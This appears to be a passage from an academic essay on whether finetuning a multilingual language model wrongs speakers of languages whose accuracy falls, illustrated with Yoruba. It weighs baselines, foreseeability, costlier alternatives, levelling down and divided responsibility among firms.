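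### When a loss wrongs a language's speakers

The standards above rank models. To accuse a developer of wronging someone requires a further argument. For finetune A and Yoruba, it would go like this:

1. Yoruba speakers had a claim to the accuracy that the starting model gave them.
2. The developer could have foreseen the loss.
3. A better option was feasible at an acceptable cost.
4. Therefore, by releasing finetune A, the developer wronged Yoruba speakers.

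The first premise can hold even if the old model still exists, because the people affected may no longer be able to get its accuracy. A programmer who can download both models may have lost nothing. But a customer whose bank has replaced the model behind its app can't switch back, and neither can someone whose posts a moderation system removes. Often only the deployer can decide whether they still get the old accuracy.

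Even when the old model is no longer available, its accuracy may not be a fair baseline. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that Rawls measured fair gains from a baseline of equality, not from people's present situation, which may itself be unjust. The starting model scores 80 in English and 40 in Yoruba. If speakers of every language have a claim to their earlier score, then a finetune that raised Yoruba to 60 but lowered English to 79 would wrong English speakers, which is hard to believe.

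The claim is more convincing if, for example, people have come to rely on a service in Yoruba or the developer has advertised that it supports Yoruba, than if it rests only on the old score. An update that makes such a service worse breaks an expectation that the developer created. A company that finetunes an open model for a new product has created no such expectation, so the first premise is much weaker in that case.

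### Foreseeing the loss

A developer may also reply that it never offered the product in Yoruba, so it could not have expected to harm anyone. This is fair if the product is used only in English. But a chat window accepts any language, and a moderation system processes whatever people post. A clear warning that the product doesn't support Yoruba can help people who choose to use it, but not people who have no choice about whether the system moderates their posts.

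The reply would also excuse a lot, because companies offer few products in most languages. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) counts only ten models for Wu Chinese, which has about 80 million speakers. Failing to offer a product in Wu may also be unfair, but for a different reason, because Wu speakers never had the benefit, while the Yoruba speakers in the example lose one they had.

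The exact loss is usually hard to predict. In the transfer experiments described earlier, knowing which languages gained most in one model was almost no help in predicting which would gain most in another. But the risk is well known, and a developer can measure the result before release by giving the original and finetuned models the same questions. A developer that skips this inexpensive test can't fairly plead ignorance. Even a careful developer might miss a loss, though, in a language that has no test and that translation systems handle badly.

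### The cost of a better option

Finetune B is the better option for Yoruba, and earlier experiments suggest that finetuning on several languages is often feasible. But with 10,000 questions in each language, B would give 1,000 more correct answers than A in Swahili and Yoruba together, and 1,100 fewer in English and Spanish. Supporters of B can reply that the model would still answer better in English and Spanish than it did before finetuning, whereas under A it would answer worse in Yoruba. Whether that difference justifies fewer correct answers overall depends partly on how many people ask questions in each language and what they use the answers for.

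The developer may be able to avoid the conflict by using A for English and Spanish and B for the other languages. The scores would be 90, 85, 66, 54 and 41, with a mean of 67.2, and every language would do at least as well as under either finetune alone. With LoRA, storing the second finetune would take little extra space. The system would have to recognise the language of each question, and people who mix languages might get the weaker model. Still, a developer that could easily have done this can't defend the Yoruba loss as necessary for better English.

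This combination also shows the problem with judging fairness by equal accuracy alone. The gap between English and Yoruba would be 49 points, compared with 43 under B. By that standard the combination is less fair than B, although English and Spanish do better and no language does worse. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, that equality can be reached by making some people worse off without helping anyone.

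Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits and found that both narrowed the gap between men and women partly by lowering results for the better-served group. They point out that reports often give only the size of the gap, so readers can't see whose results got worse. Among Sant and colleagues' finetuned models, the one trained only on Basque had the most even scores across languages, but they call this somewhat misleading because its scores were uniformly modest.

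Levelling down is a serious problem if equal accuracy is the only standard. It isn't an objection to the argument about Yoruba, which compares Yoruba with its own earlier score and doesn't require any other language to do worse. Someone can also value equality without accepting every way of reaching it. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that most egalitarians also care about people's welfare.

One proposal is to set a minimum acceptable level for every group. With a minimum of 40%, B passes in all five languages and A fails in Yoruba. With a minimum of 50%, both fail in Yoruba, and only B passes in Swahili. The level should depend on the use: 41% may be tolerable for a trivia game but would be far too low for medical advice. A minimum also makes it possible to conclude that neither finetune is good enough to release in Yoruba.

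### Whether some languages are harder to model

Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) review the research in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* and conclude that performance gaps between languages seldom come from the languages themselves. The main causes are how developers divide text into tokens, how much usable data they give each language, and interference between languages that share weights. This counts against the last reply to the third premise, which is that no better option exists because some languages are harder for a model to learn.

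For example, an early study of 21 languages found that models did worse in languages with richer systems of endings, but the effect largely disappeared when the researchers reduced each word to its dictionary form. Later work found that much of the difficulty came from tokenizers that cut words in the wrong places, so that the same ending appeared in many different fragments. When tokenizers divided words better and languages had comparable amounts of data, the richness of a language's system of endings predicted performance much less well.

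Writing systems have a similar effect, because characters in many scripts take more bytes than English letters. If a developer gives each language the same number of bytes, some languages get less content. Models without a tokenizer reduce this disadvantage but don't remove it.

Children learn whichever language they grow up with, and Shani and colleagues find no general ranking of languages by how hard they are for children to learn. This is suggestive but not decisive evidence about models, which learn from text alone. Much of the review's evidence concerns how well models predict text, which is an imperfect guide to how well they perform tasks. The usual tests may also underrepresent endangered languages, which have very little text and may have inconsistent spelling. The gaps between languages shrink when researchers correct for design choices, but they don't always disappear.

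The starting model already scored 40 in Yoruba, so the difficulty of Yoruba can't explain why the score fell to 36 after finetuning. Difficulty could explain why Yoruba started so low, or why it gained less than English under B. It is therefore a better reply to complaints about a gap or an uneven gain than to complaints about a loss.

A gap caused by scarce data isn't necessarily fair. Choudhury and Deshpande describe the view that gaps are acceptable if they reflect how much work people have put into each language, but not if they reflect luck, such as a language's similarity to English. But speakers have little control over how much work others put into their language. Blasi and colleagues found that the economic output of a language's users was a better predictor of the number of research papers about it than the number of users was.

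### One firm trains the model and another finetunes it

Hu and colleagues' distinction between intrinsic and adaptation bias suggests a way to divide responsibility. Yoruba trails English by 54 points under finetune A; 40 of those points were already there in the starting model, and finetuning added the other 14. The firm that trained the model is more responsible for the 40 points because it chose the tokenizer and the mixture of languages, while the firm that finetuned it is more responsible for the 14 because it chose the new data and decided to release the result.

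The division isn't always so clear. If the first developer gave Yoruba little attention, the starting model's Yoruba may be easy to damage, and even careful finetuning could make it worse. The first developer also knows things the second may not, such as how much Yoruba text the model was trained on. It could publish scores for each language, warn about kinds of finetuning that have caused losses, and supply small samples of text for protecting performance in languages at risk. The second developer knows who its users are and is the only one that can test the finished model before release.

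One firm's responsibility does not reduce the other's. If the first firm advertises support for Yoruba without warning that ordinary finetuning can damage it, and the second releases its version without testing it in Yoruba, both have failed. How much we should expect of each firm also depends on its resources. A small clinic that finetunes a model for its own patients can't be expected to build a Yoruba test from scratch, but a large developer could provide one for all its customers. The clinic could still ask a few Yoruba-speaking staff to try the model before patients use it.

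A third firm may run the service, and its choices can also affect languages unequally. *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding* (2025) examines a technique that speeds up a large model by having a small one draft its text. With this technique, the time and cost of producing an answer can vary between languages. If the small model's drafts are worse in Yoruba, the large model will reject more of them, and Yoruba speakers will wait longer for answers. Neither the firm that trained the large model nor the one that finetuned it would have caused that delay.

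### Differences among speakers of one language

All five standards treat each language as a unit. Choudhury and Deshpande do this deliberately, because researchers evaluate models by language. They accept that fairness to groups of people would require measuring how useful a system is to its users, and that some users might value a predictive keyboard more than a model's high score on a language test. An argument that an unequal result wrongs someone has to be about people, and speakers of the same language can fare very differently.

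Blasi and colleagues found that question answering was about 10% less useful, by their measure, to speakers of Coastal Swahili in Tanzania than to Swahili speakers in Kenya. Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard (2022), in *Are Pretrained Multilingual Models Equally Fair across Languages?*, tested three older models on fill-in-the-blank sentences from people of different genders and native languages. The models performed about equally well for these groups in Spanish but showed large differences between them in German.

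A finetune can therefore raise a language's overall score while making some of its speakers worse off. Suppose that three quarters of the Swahili questions in the example come from one region and a quarter from another. The starting model scores 50 on the first set and 42 on the second, for an overall score of 48. Finetune B could reach its 54 by scoring 60 on the first set and 36 on the second, which would leave the second group of Swahili speakers six points worse off. With the groups divided this way, finetune B's lowest score would be 36, below the starting model's lowest score of 40, so under maximin it would be better to keep the starting model.

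Dividing speakers into ever smaller groups doesn't fully solve the problem. Castro (2023), in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that equal accuracy between groups determines only ratios within a population and doesn't give each individual the same chance of an accurate result. Scores for small groups are also less certain. A developer can still start with the divisions most likely to matter, such as region and dialect, and ask speakers from each group whether the model has become worse for them.
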